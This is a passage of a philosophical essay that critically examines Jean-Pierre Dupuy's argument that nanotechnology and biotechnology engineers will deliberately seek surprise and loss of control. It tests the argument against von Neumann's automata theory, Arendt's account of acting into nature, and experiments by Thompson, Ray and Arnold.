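Three of the four NBIC fields are technologies. The fourth is cognitive science, and Dupuy gives it the leading role, partly because in the American report's verse, cognitive scientists do the thinking. He also makes a historical argument, which Ferrari summarises. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the brain as a computing machine. Max Delbrück and his colleagues, who studied viruses that infect bacteria, then did the same for life, and in the late 1960s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky took a mechanistic view of nature. In this account, the mechanistic view was applied first to the mind, then to life and then to nature, the reverse of the order one might have expected.

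In 1943 the neuropsychiatrist McCulloch and the young logician Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires only if enough of its inputs are active. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if either is enough. A third kind, which an active input prevents from firing, computes "not", and the three can be wired together to compute any combination of these operations.

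The cyberneticians concluded that a network of such neurons could compute any behaviour that someone can describe unambiguously in a finite number of words. This condition is demanding, since nobody can describe exactly how they recognise a friend's face. Dupuy's account of engineers who want surprises starts from von Neumann's doubts about this condition.

The history holds only if "machine" means "computer", because Descartes described animals as machines in 1637, three centuries before McCulloch and Pitts. Dupuy also writes that comparing the genome to a computer program enabled molecular biologists to formulate their "central dogma". Francis Crick, who named the dogma in the 1950s, meant that once information about a sequence has passed into a protein, it cannot get out again. His claim uses the language of information but does not depend on comparing the genome to a program.

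Goffi's *Nanotechnologies, nano-luddisme, néo-luddisme* (2012) sides with the ETC Group, which thought that nanotechnology had the leading role. Roco and Bainbridge based the convergence on the unity of matter at the nanoscale. Genes, microchips and nerve cells all consist of atoms, so tools that work at that scale might combine them. A reader can accept this without deciding whether the brain computes. Because Roco and Bainbridge gave this as their reason, and the verse was a joke, it is a better guide than the verse to what they thought they were doing.

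### The mind at both ends of the seesaw

The title of Dupuy's later essay, "Cybernetics Is an Antihumanism", refers to an old dispute over cybernetics. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought cybernetics was the high point of the human ambition to master everything, but French thinkers after the war used it to show that there was no master. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan replaced Freud's death wish with the senseless repetition of an automaton. In the anthropology of Claude Lévi-Strauss, symbolic thought became a mechanism that works without people's awareness.

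Dupuy argues that cybernetics elevated the mind and reduced it to an object at the same time. He compares the mind that mechanizes itself to a seesaw. At one end is the mind as maker, which hopes to take apart, copy and improve minds as it pleases, and at the other is the mind as the object being worked on. One end can rise only if the other goes down, because people can reshape themselves at will only if they first regard themselves as objects.

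Dupuy thinks that people who see all minds as circuits forget to apply this view to themselves. For example, a surgeon who treats severe depression by placing an electrode in the brain treats the patient's mood as the output of a circuit and decides what that output should be. If she believes that all minds are circuits, then her decision is an output too. Dupuy objects that cognitive scientists are inconsistent materialists, who say the human subject belongs to the material world but treat it as if it stood outside. Other critics usually object to the materialism itself.

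This is a shrewd remark about attitudes, but Dupuy has not shown a contradiction. A surgeon is an organism and can operate on organisms, and a computer can rewrite its own program. To show a contradiction, he needs the premise that a machine cannot have reasons for what it does, and many philosophers deny that premise. It matters most for his ethics, where he argues that people who see themselves as mechanisms undermine their authority to decide what to do with their new powers.

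### Knowing by making

Dupuy also thinks that NBIC will change what it means to know. He starts from Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples who defended the humanities against the followers of Descartes. Vico held that the true and the made are interchangeable (*verum et factum convertuntur*), so we can truly know only what we have made. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)* explains, this reversed the Cartesian ranking of the sciences. For Vico, only God, who made nature, can know it, but human beings can understand the civil world they made. Dupuy dates the principle to Vico's *New Science* of 1725, although Vico had already published it in 1710.

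Following Hannah Arendt, Dupuy says scientists found a way to learn about things they had not made, by using experiments and models to imitate the processes that produced them. With NBIC they would go further and try to know nature by remaking it. But he argues that they would then know only their own product and no longer nature. Eventually the idea of a nature that exists apart from us would seem out of date, and so would the difference between a scientist and an engineer.

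He saw an early sign of this in patent law, which depends on telling inventions from discoveries, a distinction that had become hard to draw in biotechnology. The US Supreme Court later drew it for genes, ruling in 2013 that a company could not patent a human gene merely for isolating it but could patent a synthetic version that does not occur in nature.

Chemistry offers a good test of the larger claim. Chemists often confirm the structure of a natural substance by making it from scratch and comparing their product with the natural one. If the two differ, they conclude that they had the structure wrong. This works only because there is an original that they did not make. Dupuy's conclusion would follow if scientists stopped making such comparisons, or studied only organisms with no natural counterpart.

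Vico's principle that a maker understands a thing because he made it also fits badly with non-mastery. Dupuy's engineer of tomorrow makes a thing and then has to explore it to find out what it does. If the result surprises him, making it has not given him the knowledge that Vico promised. So if Dupuy is right about the engineers, NBIC is closer to a counterexample to Vico's principle than to the "ultimate fulfilment" Dupuy calls it.

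### Metaphors that are false but work

Dupuy draws on Henri Atlan, a French biophysicist and philosopher, to explain why people who treat life as a machine get such good results even if life is not really one. Molecular biologists and cognitive scientists built their fields on metaphors of machinery and information. Those metaphors may be false, and may still give people a power over living things that nobody had before.

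A technique can work even if the assumption behind it is wrong or incomplete. A navigator who assumes that the stars circle a motionless Earth can still find his position at sea. In 1978 scientists got bacteria to produce human insulin by giving them the genes for it, which looks much like loading a program onto a new computer. The method works even though the program metaphor leaves out the role of the cell. A person's liver cells and nerve cells contain essentially the same genome, so what the genome does depends on the cell around it.

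Dupuy predicts that as the technologies succeed, people will find the mechanical picture of life impossible to dispute, until nobody can see that it is an illusion.

His own paper with Grinbaum, from later the same year, counts against this. They wrote that ideas about complexity and self-organization were already displacing the metaphors that treat the mind or the genome as a computer program. Biologists had cloned animals by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg, whose contents reset the genome, so the genome evidently did not control development alone. Biologists had also discovered prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, which Dupuy and Grinbaum took as proof that self-replication does not require DNA. They called the sequencing of the human genome a "timid beginning" of this change. If they were right, sequencing helped biologists see the limits of the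 program metaphor, even though it was one of the metaphor's greatest successes.

A metaphysical assumption is supposed to be untestable, yet Dupuy and Grinbaum use these laboratory findings as evidence against this one. If the findings count, the program metaphor is at least partly a scientific idea that biologists can correct. Dupuy could reply that biologists gave up one metaphor but kept the deeper belief, since a self-organizing system is still a mechanism of some kind. But then "machine" covers almost anything that obeys the laws of nature, and it is hard to say what a biologist would have to believe to avoid Dupuy's criticism.

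### One report and thousands of laboratories

Dupuy's evidence consists mainly of an official report, a humorous verse, some popular books and the history of cybernetics. He also cites a few remarks by working scientists, such as Lannoo's praise for Drexler's book and a Technion researcher's comment on "the beauty of using biology" to position nanotubes, but these are too few to show what most researchers assumed. He and Grinbaum admitted that most of the field's products at the time were nanomaterials, whose main problem was toxicity. Chemists can make such materials, including the zinc oxide particles used in sunscreen, without a theory of the mind.

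Researchers who work with living matter seem to disagree about what it is. Ferrari describes two cultures in nanobiotechnology. Those who think like engineers see nature in mechanical terms and write about "molecular machines" and "nanometre-sized factories" in the cell. Those who think like chemists see nature as autonomous and able to renew itself, and some try to imitate it. She also finds that both groups tend to treat nature as something they can mould. Her account supports a weaker version of Dupuy's thesis, in which the mechanical view is influential but has a rival, as Popper would have expected.

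Goffi, a philosopher in Grenoble, a centre of French nanotechnology, criticises Dupuy more harshly. He accuses Dupuy of attributing to NBIC's supporters a programme that officially belongs to the transhumanists. Dupuy had written in 2006 that the dream behind nanobiotechnology was to become God. Goffi replies that Roco and Bainbridge called for preserving human identity and dignity, and wrote that people and their society would have ultimate control.

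Goffi also points out that Descartes wrote of making human beings "*comme* maîtres et possesseurs" of nature, *as it were* its masters and possessors, a qualification that people often leave out. Descartes may have thought that nature was too complicated to master completely, or that it already belonged to God. Goffi regards both Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* and the American report as largely promotional, and thinks that readers who take such writing literally will find more arrogance in it than is there.

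Goffi is right that a sales pitch is poor evidence of what its writers believe. But his quotations count only against the charge of wanting to be God. An official can promise to protect human dignity and still think that a human being is a machine. A sales pitch is also evidence about its audience, because Roco and Bainbridge presumably wrote what they expected funders to like. Goffi himself calls the report an especially grandiose form of technological utopianism.

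Dupuy therefore has a reasonable case about how people promoted NBIC and a weak one about what most researchers assumed. Better evidence would come from interviews, grant applications and time spent in laboratories. It could show, for example, what biologists do when a cell behaves in a way their model did not predict. If they always look for a missing part and never question the model's mechanical picture, Dupuy is probably right about them.

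### If and then

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) later attacked much of the ethical writing on nanotechnology for a different reason. He objected to a common sleight of hand in which a writer starts with an "if", some remote technical possibility, and moves to a "then" that demands attention now. The writer drops the condition in the process. For example, a writer might begin by saying that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder, and end by claiming that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

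Another of his examples concerns implants that let paralysed people spell out words on a screen. Participants in a workshop noted that the speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and that with similar progress it might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought nothing justified extending the trend like this. The forecast proved too optimistic but not absurd. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that let a paralysed woman communicate at 62 words a minute, against about 160 in ordinary conversation. The device picks up the signals her brain produces when she tries to speak and does not read her thoughts, a distinction Nordmann had insisted on.

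He gives three reasons for avoiding speculation of this kind. It depends on believing too readily in what engineers will be able to do. It also wastes scarce ethical concern on incredible futures when present technologies need attention. The third reason, which is more philosophical, is that we cannot intelligibly imagine ourselves as something other than what we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge a radically improved human being. He contrasts this speculation with the response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, without calling for an ethics of life under water.

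Nordmann treats Dupuy as an ally, although Dupuy might seem an obvious target because he writes about technologies that mostly did not exist. He credits Dupuy with the most forceful criticism of the "algorithmic" conception of nature and the self, and reports his view that this conception is already a catastrophe, whether or not a future disaster follows. Nordmann's own advice to examine the visions behind research that has funding now is very close to Dupuy's method. For example, if biomedical researchers think of human cells as factories whose broken machinery they can repair, they are already challenging the way people understand themselves.

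The objection does apply to Dupuy's prediction that human beings would never again encounter anything but a world in the image of their own artificial creations. The prediction treats a possibility as a settled outcome, because it assumes a power to remake nature that nobody had in 2004. His criticism of the way people already talk about life and mind does not rely on that assumption.

Dupuy and Grinbaum reply that ideas have effects whether or not anyone builds the devices. This protects this second kind of criticism but commits them to a factual claim, which they support by quoting the European report of 2004. In that report, Nordmann wrote that the idea of converging technologies would prove "productive" even if little of it came about. He was writing about its value as a guide to research, so the quotation does not show that the idea changes how people see themselves. Such effects do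 occur in other fields. For instance, psychologists have found that people who hear mental illness explained as a biological fault tend to blame patients less but also to expect less recovery. Dupuy and Grinbaum offer no comparable evidence about NBIC.

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, took a middle position. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies if those who speculate make clear what anyone can know about the future, but he considers it exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. By that standard, Dupuy's account of NBIC could change how officials think about the whole programme, but they could not use it to decide which experiments to fund or stop.

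## Why would an engineer set out to lose control?

Dupuy concludes that the promoters of NBIC will aim at non-mastery. One would expect the opposite if they really thought of life as a machine, since people generally build machines to control them.

### The argument in six steps

Dupuy never wrote the argument out as a list. Put together from Dupuy's article in *Annales des Mines* and the paper by Dupuy and Grinbaum, it runs as follows:

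1. Some behaviour is so complex that the simplest way to describe it is to describe the structure that produces it. Dupuy takes this from a lecture that John von Neumann gave in 1948.
2. Below a certain threshold of complexity, a machine can make only machines simpler than itself. Above the threshold, it can make more complex ones. This also comes from von Neumann.
3. An engineer who works with such systems therefore can't start from a function and design a structure to perform it. He has to build the structure first and then find out what it can do.
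4. Anyone who wants to make life has to reproduce its essential capacity, which is to create something radically new.
5. The engineer will therefore judge his success by how much his creations surprise him.
6. So he will be a sorcerer's apprentice on purpose, and human beings will lose control of their creations by design.

In Goethe's poem, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water for a bath, forgets the word that stops it and floods the house. He loses control through incompetence, whereas Dupuy's engineer gives it up deliberately to see what his creation will do.

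Steps 1 to 3 are about what engineers can know, and an engineer could accept them while regretting that they are true. Steps 4 and 5 are about what engineers want.

### Too complex to describe

Von Neumann gave the lecture, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, on 20 September 1948 at a conference on the brain in Pasadena. He accepted McCulloch and Pitts's result that their networks can produce any behaviour that someone can describe fully in words, but asked how long the description would have to be.

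One can easily describe how an animal might recognise triangles with straight sides. But a full description must also cover triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps and triangles that appear only as a patch of shading, and the list keeps growing. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the ability to see that one thing looks like another, which von Neumann called visual analogy. He thought nobody could say whether describing the whole ability would take thousands of volumes or millions. The simplest definition of it might be a wiring diagram of the part of the brain that does the seeing.

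Dupuy therefore reports step 1 correctly, but it was a guess that von Neumann hedged. In the discussion afterwards, von Neumann even thought it quite likely that within 10 or 20 years people could write down what the nervous system outwardly does. But he worried that a network built from such a description might be too large to fit into the universe.

Step 3 is Dupuy's own. Von Neumann concluded from the same difficulty that people needed a new theory, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could build much more complex automata without "a very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information". He wanted to understand before building, while Dupuy's engineer does the reverse. Dupuy and Grinbaum write that von Neumann "prophesied" that the builder of automata would soon feel as helpless before his creation as people do before complex natural phenomena. The lecture's passages on complexity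 contain no such prophecy. In the discussion, McCulloch in fact envied von Neumann because von Neumann's machines came with a blueprint of what they were supposed to do and how, while a psychiatrist has to work on "an alien, or enemy's, machine".

Von Neumann came closer to Dupuy's view the following year, in lectures at the University of Illinois. In the posthumous edition (von Neumann 1966), he says it is easier to predict what a simple object will do than to build it, but that in the complicated parts of logic it is harder to say what an object can do than to produce it.

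The same is true of some simple rules. One such rule takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 26, it reaches 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232, and the practical way to find this out is to do the arithmetic. A rule therefore doesn't have to pass a threshold of complexity to surprise the person who wrote it.

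Complexity does not make surprise inevitable either. By von Neumann's count, the computers of 1948 had at most a few tens of thousands of elements. The largest chips now have more than a hundred billion transistors, and engineers designed them without using his theory. They started from the function, dividing each chip into blocks with fixed functions and testing the blocks.

Dupuy and Grinbaum illustrate von Neumann's conjecture with a sentence from *The Economist* of March 2003, which predicted that engineers would not know how to make nanomachines until they started building them. Those engineers know what they want to make but not yet how to make it, which is a different kind of ignorance from that of Dupuy's engineer, who already has the thing but does not know what it does.

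### A machine that makes more complex machines

Von Neumann's second idea starts from a puzzle. A machine that builds another must apparently contain a complete description of it, as well as the equipment to build it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living things have offspring as complex as themselves and have sometimes become more complex as they evolved.

Von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. He imagined it floating in a reservoir of spare parts, with three units. Unit A builds whatever a set of instructions describes. Unit B copies the instructions. Unit C makes A build a new machine and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe A, B and C together, the result is a complete copy of the original, including its instructions. If they also describe some extra device, F, the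 machine makes both a copy of itself and an F. Von Neumann compared the instructions to a gene, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

He thought that machines below some minimum level of complexity can probably make only simpler machines, while those above it can copy themselves or "construct higher entities". Step 2 is therefore accurate as well. But a machine can build something more complex than itself because someone has given it longer instructions, and whoever wrote them presumably knows what they are for. The results become surprising when the instructions change by accident. Most such changes are lethal, but a change in the part that describes F leaves a machine that still copies itself and now makes something other than F.

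Dupuy and Grinbaum merge this idea with the first one. They write that von Neumann supposed the threshold above which complexity can grow is also the point at which an object's structure becomes simpler than a description of its properties. In his lecture the two ideas are separate, and his own machine shows why they should stay that way. It is above the threshold for growth, yet its behavior is easy to describe: it copies itself and makes an F. An engineer could pass that threshold and still know exactly what he was building. Dupuy needs the conjecture about description to get to step 3, and the conjecture about self-copying machines adds little to it.

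### Making life and wanting surprises

Step 4 of the argument turns from knowledge to desire. Dupuy writes that someone who wants to make life cannot help wanting to reproduce its power to create.

Von Neumann would have agreed that this power is the interesting part. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered self-copying alone trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for the minimum complexity that evolution requires. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that he also hoped for machines that could do useful tasks as well as reproduce.

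But a person can want to make a thing without wanting everything that the thing can do. A surgeon who wants an artificial heart does not want one that can have a heart attack. Brewers depend on living yeast but try to prevent it from evolving, because yeast that has changed makes different beer. They keep the original strain in cold storage and go back to it. Evolution also happens in populations over many generations, and a living thing such as a mule, which is almost always sterile, will almost certainly never contribute to it.

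In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy tries to close this gap by calling a self-organizing system "another word for life". That can't be right, since a traffic jam organizes itself but isn't alive. Step 4 therefore applies only to engineers who want to make living things that go on evolving. Step 5 is reasonable for them, because if they want novelty, a creation that only did what they expected would be a failure.

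### Acting into nature

Dupuy took the history behind his argument from *The Human Condition*, where Arendt distinguishes making from acting. A carpenter who makes a table has a model in mind, knows when he has finished and can take the table apart if he dislikes it. Acting means starting something among other people, who will respond in ways nobody can fully predict or undo. A speech that sets off a revolution is an action in this sense.

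Arendt thought that scientists had begun to act "into nature". They had gone from observing nature to provoking natural processes in experiments, and then to starting processes that would never have occurred on Earth without them, such as thermonuclear explosions. She illustrated the attitude with a quip by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who had said that basic research was what he was doing when he didn't know what he was doing. She feared that some of these new processes would be "processes of no return". People can forgive one another for what they have set off, or limit the damage by keeping promises, but forgiveness and promises have no effect on a chain reaction.

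Dupuy and Grinbaum think that Arendt's account "applies perfectly well" to NBIC. It explains well how human power can grow faster than human control, but it does not describe people who want to lose control. The passage they quote begins with an attempt to eliminate action, because it is so uncertain, by treating human affairs as something that people could plan and manufacture. In Arendt's view, the attempt channelled the capacity for action into nature and increased the uncertainty it was meant to reduce.

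When Dupuy quotes the passage again in the Metanexus essay, he starts after that sentence. He then writes "therefore" and concludes that human beings will lose control of their creations "by design", though Arendt supports only the claim that they will lose control, not that they will intend to.

### Kelly's remark

In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy also quotes "the American applied physicist Kevin Kelly" as saying that "the power of a technology is proportional to its inherent out-of-controlness". Kelly seemed to say openly what Dupuy had already been attributing to engineers, and added that a technology nobody can worry about is not revolutionary enough.

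Kelly is a journalist and editor, not a physicist, and left university after a year. According to *Kelly, Kevin*, a profile on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he edited the *Whole Earth Review*, helped to found *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999, the year before it published Joy's essay. His publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Kevin Kelly*, doesn't mention physics either. The mistake matters because Dupuy needs evidence of what engineers want, and Kelly writes about engineers, as Broderick did, without being one.

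Dupuy took the remark from "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a piece on Kelly's website that shares its title with an April 2000 debate at Stanford University. Kelly and Joy both took part in the debate. In that context, the line about worry sounds like a reply to people such as Joy that their fear means the technology must be important.

Taken literally, the remark about power is false. A jet engine would not become more powerful if pilots found it harder to control. Kelly probably meant something milder, because he immediately explains "out-of-controlness" as an "ability to surprise and be generative". That milder claim includes step 5 but not step 6.

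Kelly's other writings support the milder reading. In *Out of Control*, his 1994 book on beehives, ecosystems and other systems that nobody directs, he argued that as people make their machines more complex, they must also make them more biological "in order to manage them". Kelly (2026), in *Still Out of Control*, calls the 1994 title his biggest regret and writes that the book is "not about losing control" but about "a new kind of para-control". He does not define the word there, but a beekeeper has something like it, since she chooses the site, divides the colony and takes the honey without directing individual bees. Dupuy could object that Kelly is reinterpreting his book 32 years later, but the book already discussed managing complex machines.

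### Descartes, Wiener and von Neumann

The idea of non-mastery explains Dupuy's impatience with philosophers who say that Descartes's dream went wrong. In their account, engineers sought control but failed to achieve it, so the remedy is more control, applied one level higher. If engineers now want to be surprised, this account is wrong about their aim, and it would be pointless to urge them to control things better.

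Dupuy is inconsistent about non-mastery. Two pages after announcing it in the *Annales des Mines* article, he writes that people can hope to manipulate an artificial nature at will and even manufacture it according to their desires and ends. In the Metanexus essay, he says that man has never been so close to fulfilling Descartes's promise. Someone who gets nature to match his desires has mastered it. Dupuy is fond of paradoxes and would probably accept this one, but it leaves the reader unsure what the engineers want. He also dismisses the philosophers' remedy too quickly. If some engineers do choose to start processes they cannot control, other people will have to decide whether to let them, which can fairly be called "mastering our mastery".

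Dupuy traces the two attitudes to Wiener, for control, and von Neumann, for complexity. The contrast is useful for distinguishing the two ideas, but it describes the two men poorly.

Wiener, whom Dupuy treats as the champion of control, warned forty years before Dupuy wrote that people might lose control of machines. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he discussed a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, at draughts. He also retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Dupuy later used, to warn that a machine will do what people ask of it even if they wanted something else.

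Von Neumann did not know how to describe a brain, but he worked hard to keep complicated machines under control, and he spent much of the discussion in 1948 on how to make them reliable. He considered a machine that makes one error in ten billion operations. On a problem of a trillion operations, it would make about 100 errors and be useless. If three such machines instead work side by side, compare results after every operation and follow the majority, the chance that they fail anywhere in the problem is about one in 33 million.

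In a footnote to his paper for the European Commission's workshop, Dupuy writes that Marvin Minsky, whom he calls von Neumann's doctoral student, regarded von Neumann's attack on McCulloch's approach as an aberration and an admission of weakness. (Minsky's official supervisor was another Princeton mathematician, Albert Tucker.) Minsky later supervised Drexler's dissertation on nanotechnology. Dupuy enjoys the irony, but it counts against him, because by his own genealogy the most famous programme in nanotechnology traces back to Minsky, who rejected the argument on which Dupuy bases non-mastery.

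### How the claim changed with the audience

Dupuy put the last two steps differently in each text:

| Text | How engineers will judge success | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|
| Dupuy, February 2004 | More by surprise than by meeting a specification | Technoscience aims at non-mastery, and the apprentice acts on purpose |
| Paper for the European Commission, March 2004 | They know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them | Starting uncontrolled processes will be a temptation, even a task or a duty |
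| Dupuy and Grinbaum, winter 2004 | As in March | As in March |
| Dupuy and Roure, November 2004 | At least as much by surprise as by meeting a specification | No non-mastery and no apprentice |
| Metanexus essay, about 2008 | Only to the extent that the creation can surprise them | Design now means "non-mastery and out-of-controlness" |

"More than", "at least as much as" and "only" are three different claims. The official version is the easiest to defend, because it allows for an engineer who wants to discover something and also wants it to work. For the same reason, step 6 does not follow from it. If meeting the specification is still half of the engineer's aim, he can include a requirement that he be able to switch the thing off.

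Dupuy and Roure softened other claims too. They say that the philosophers miss the essential point, whereas the February version said they had "understood nothing". They describe the wish to make life as an imaginary aim that underlies the programme, which is weaker than calling it a plan. They also credit von Neumann with Dupuy's step 3, saying that he had already foreseen the engineer as an explorer. Roure may have insisted on the milder wording, or Dupuy may have thought it more suitable for ministers. The version Dupuy published about four years later is the strongest of all, so he had not changed his mind.

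### A circuit that nobody designed

All versions from 2004 except the two English papers name fields that already work in the new way, including genetic algorithms. The most striking case at the time was an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved in 1996.

Thompson used a chip that its user can rewire. It contains a grid of small cells, and a string of bits determines what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. He used 100 of the cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He wanted the circuit to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz by producing 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the waves, but Thompson left it out. A cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, so the cells were far too fast to do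 the timing in any obvious way.

He started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored how differently the chip responded to the tones. Higher-scoring strings had more offspring, which the computer made by combining pairs of strings and flipping a few bits at random. After about 5,000 generations, the best circuit told the tones apart almost perfectly. This took 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or about two weeks of continuous testing. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, a number with 542 digits, so the search covered only a tiny fraction of them.

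Thompson could not explain how the winning circuit worked. It used fewer than 40 of the cells. Five of the cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse if he held them at a constant value. They presumably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or some other stray electrical effect. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius, roughly the range in which it had evolved.

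The experiment is good evidence for step 1, since nobody had a simpler description of the circuit than the circuit itself, but it is poor evidence for step 5. Thompson fixed the specification before he began, and the computer scored every circuit only against that specification. He was surprised by the structure, whereas Dupuy's engineer starts with a structure and looks for surprising functions. Thompson also didn't treat the surprise as the measure of success. He later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures at once, so that the winning circuits would have to work on all of them.

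Thompson's work still partly supports Dupuy. Thompson gave up some control deliberately, because he thought the usual rules for keeping circuits predictable also excluded good designs. The drawback is that someone who does not know how a circuit works will find it hard to repair the circuit or predict when it will fail. But Thompson could switch the circuit off or overwrite it whenever he liked.

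### From surprise to loss of control

The weakest point in the argument is the move from step 5 to step 6. The French word *maîtrise*, like the English "mastery", can mean understanding, as in mastering a language, or command, as in mastering a horse. An engineer who wants to be surprised gives up some understanding, but losing control means losing command, the ability to correct, contain or stop what one has made.

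Failing to understand something is different from losing control of it. Thompson controlled his circuit without understanding it, and a person can understand why a boulder is rolling downhill without being able to stop it.

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, came closer than Thompson to the engineer Dupuy had in mind. He worked on artificial life, which is also on Dupuy's list of fields. In 1990 he wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and let the copies mutate and compete for space in a computer's memory. Parasites soon appeared, programs of 45 instructions that could not copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. Ray had not specified any of this, and the result made his experiment famous. He wanted to be surprised, but he took care not to lose control. He ran the programs on a simulated computer inside the real one, so that they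 could not run anywhere else.

Von Neumann had explained in 1948 why this combination is possible. The biologist Paul Weiss doubted that a designer could provide for every disturbance that a nervous system survives. Von Neumann replied that a designer has to foresee only the kind of trouble, not each instance of it. Armour plate that withstands impacts up to a certain strength will do so whatever gun is fired at it, even one of a new design.

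Dupuy could reasonably reply that armour works only if its designer has correctly estimated how hard the blow can be, whereas the engineer of step 4 wants a creation that goes beyond what anyone estimated. Such a creation might bypass the armour altogether. The more radical the novelty he hopes for, the less he can promise to contain it. This shows that someone who wants radical novelty has to accept some risk of losing control, but not that he wants to lose it, just as patients accept that an operation will hurt without wanting the pain.

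Dupuy considers only two kinds of sorcerer's apprentice, one who is careless or incompetent and one who acts on purpose. He leaves out the engineer who sees the danger and goes ahead for some other reason. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, a paper for the same 1948 conference, McCulloch wrote of machines "whose evolution competition will compel us to foster". People under such pressure may take the risk without wanting to be surprised. Step 6, as Dupuy worded it, is true only if some engineers would consider a working off switch a defect.

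## Do engineers of matter and living things seek what they cannot control?

Dupuy made his prediction about the engineer of tomorrow in 2004, so there are now more than twenty years of engineering to compare it with. "Non-mastery" is too vague for that comparison, because it can mean that makers do not understand a thing, cannot predict what it will do, or cannot correct, contain or stop it. A maker can fail to understand a thing and still be able to control it in these ways, as with Thompson's evolved circuit. The comparison must also distinguish makers who want to be ignorant, surprised or powerless from those who merely put up with it.

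Anyone who knows mechanics understands how a die rolls, but nobody can predict how it will land. Doctors predicted aspirin's effects quite well for more than seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. People can also want surprise without wanting to lose control. Readers of detective stories enjoy not knowing the ending, but they would not enjoy a book they couldn't close.

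Whether people can contain or stop a living thing often depends on when they try. In 1859 a settler named Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in southern Australia so that he could shoot them. A few people with dogs could probably have removed them all within the week. Fifty years later rabbits had spread across much of the continent. Austin wanted the rabbits to breed, but nothing suggests that he wanted a plague.

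### Evolving an enzyme

Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, seeks surprises in her work making new enzymes. Like other proteins, an enzyme is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. A chain of 300 has 5,700 variants that differ by one amino acid and about 16 million that differ by two. When Arnold began this work, chemists could rarely predict which variants would be improvements.

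Her method, directed evolution, does not require this knowledge. She copies the gene for an existing enzyme inaccurately, so that many copies contain an error or two, and puts the copies into bacteria, which make the variant enzymes. She tests the variants on the reaction she wants, keeps the best one and starts again from its gene. In 1993 she and a colleague reported using this method on an enzyme that digests proteins but hardly works in a strong industrial solvent. After several rounds, the enzyme was 256 times as active in the solvent as the original.

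In 2016 her group tried to join carbon to silicon, a reaction that no known organism performs. They found that a protein from a bacterium in Icelandic hot springs catalyzed the reaction weakly. Changing three of the protein's amino acids made it about 15 times as effective as the best catalysts chemists had designed.

Arnold (2018), in *Innovation by Evolution*, her Nobel lecture, calls nature "by far the best engineer of all time". In the abstract of a lecture with the same title, she says that evolution can innovate as well as optimise, and that it gets round "our profound ignorance of how a protein's sequence encodes its function". So she welcomes unpredictability because it produces new chemistry, but she only tolerates the ignorance. She also keeps full control, since the enzyme can't copy itself, she makes the choice that ends every round, and the process stops if she does. People in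 the field say "you get what you screen for" as a warning about careless tests, but the saying also describes the experimenter's control over the process.

Dupuy and Roure's cautious version, in which engineers value surprise at least as much as meeting a specification, describes Arnold rather well, but she doesn't fit the stronger versions, in which wanting surprise leads to wanting non-mastery. However, an enzyme isn't alive, and Dupuy's argument is strongest for people who want to make living things.

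### Three kinds of nanomachine

Scientists who work at the nanoscale call many things machines. In *Nanomachine*, Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet (2007) asked what these scientists mean by the word, and treated Dupuy's claim about non-mastery as testable against the technical literature.

Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet begin with the Cartesian machine, such as a clock. Each of its parts has one job, and its maker knows what every part is for and what the whole will do. They contrast it with the complex machine, a concept they take from von Neumann. The parts and the whole of a complex machine shape one another, so people have to run it to find out how it behaves. They write that escaping its inventor's control is the very essence of such a machine. Like Dupuy, they infer loss of control from unpredictability, and they add no argument for this step.

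They take another kind of machine from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote about technical objects in 1958. What he calls a "concrete" machine relies on its surroundings to work. His example is a turbine designed by the engineer Jean Guimbal to sit inside the water pipe of a power station. A generator small enough to fit in the pipe would normally overheat, so Guimbal put it in a casing full of oil. The oil lubricates the generator, carries heat to the casing and keeps the water out, while the water both drives the turbine and carries away the heat. The machine would be useless in open air, but in the pipe it cools itself better the faster it turns, because it stirs the oil and water more.

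According to Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet, nobody can deduce a concrete machine from general principles, and there is always more in it than its inventor had in mind. Yet they think it gives the engineer better control than a conventional design. This undermines what they had accepted about complex machines. If Guimbal can control his turbine even though there is more in it than he planned, unpredictability alone does not put a machine out of control.

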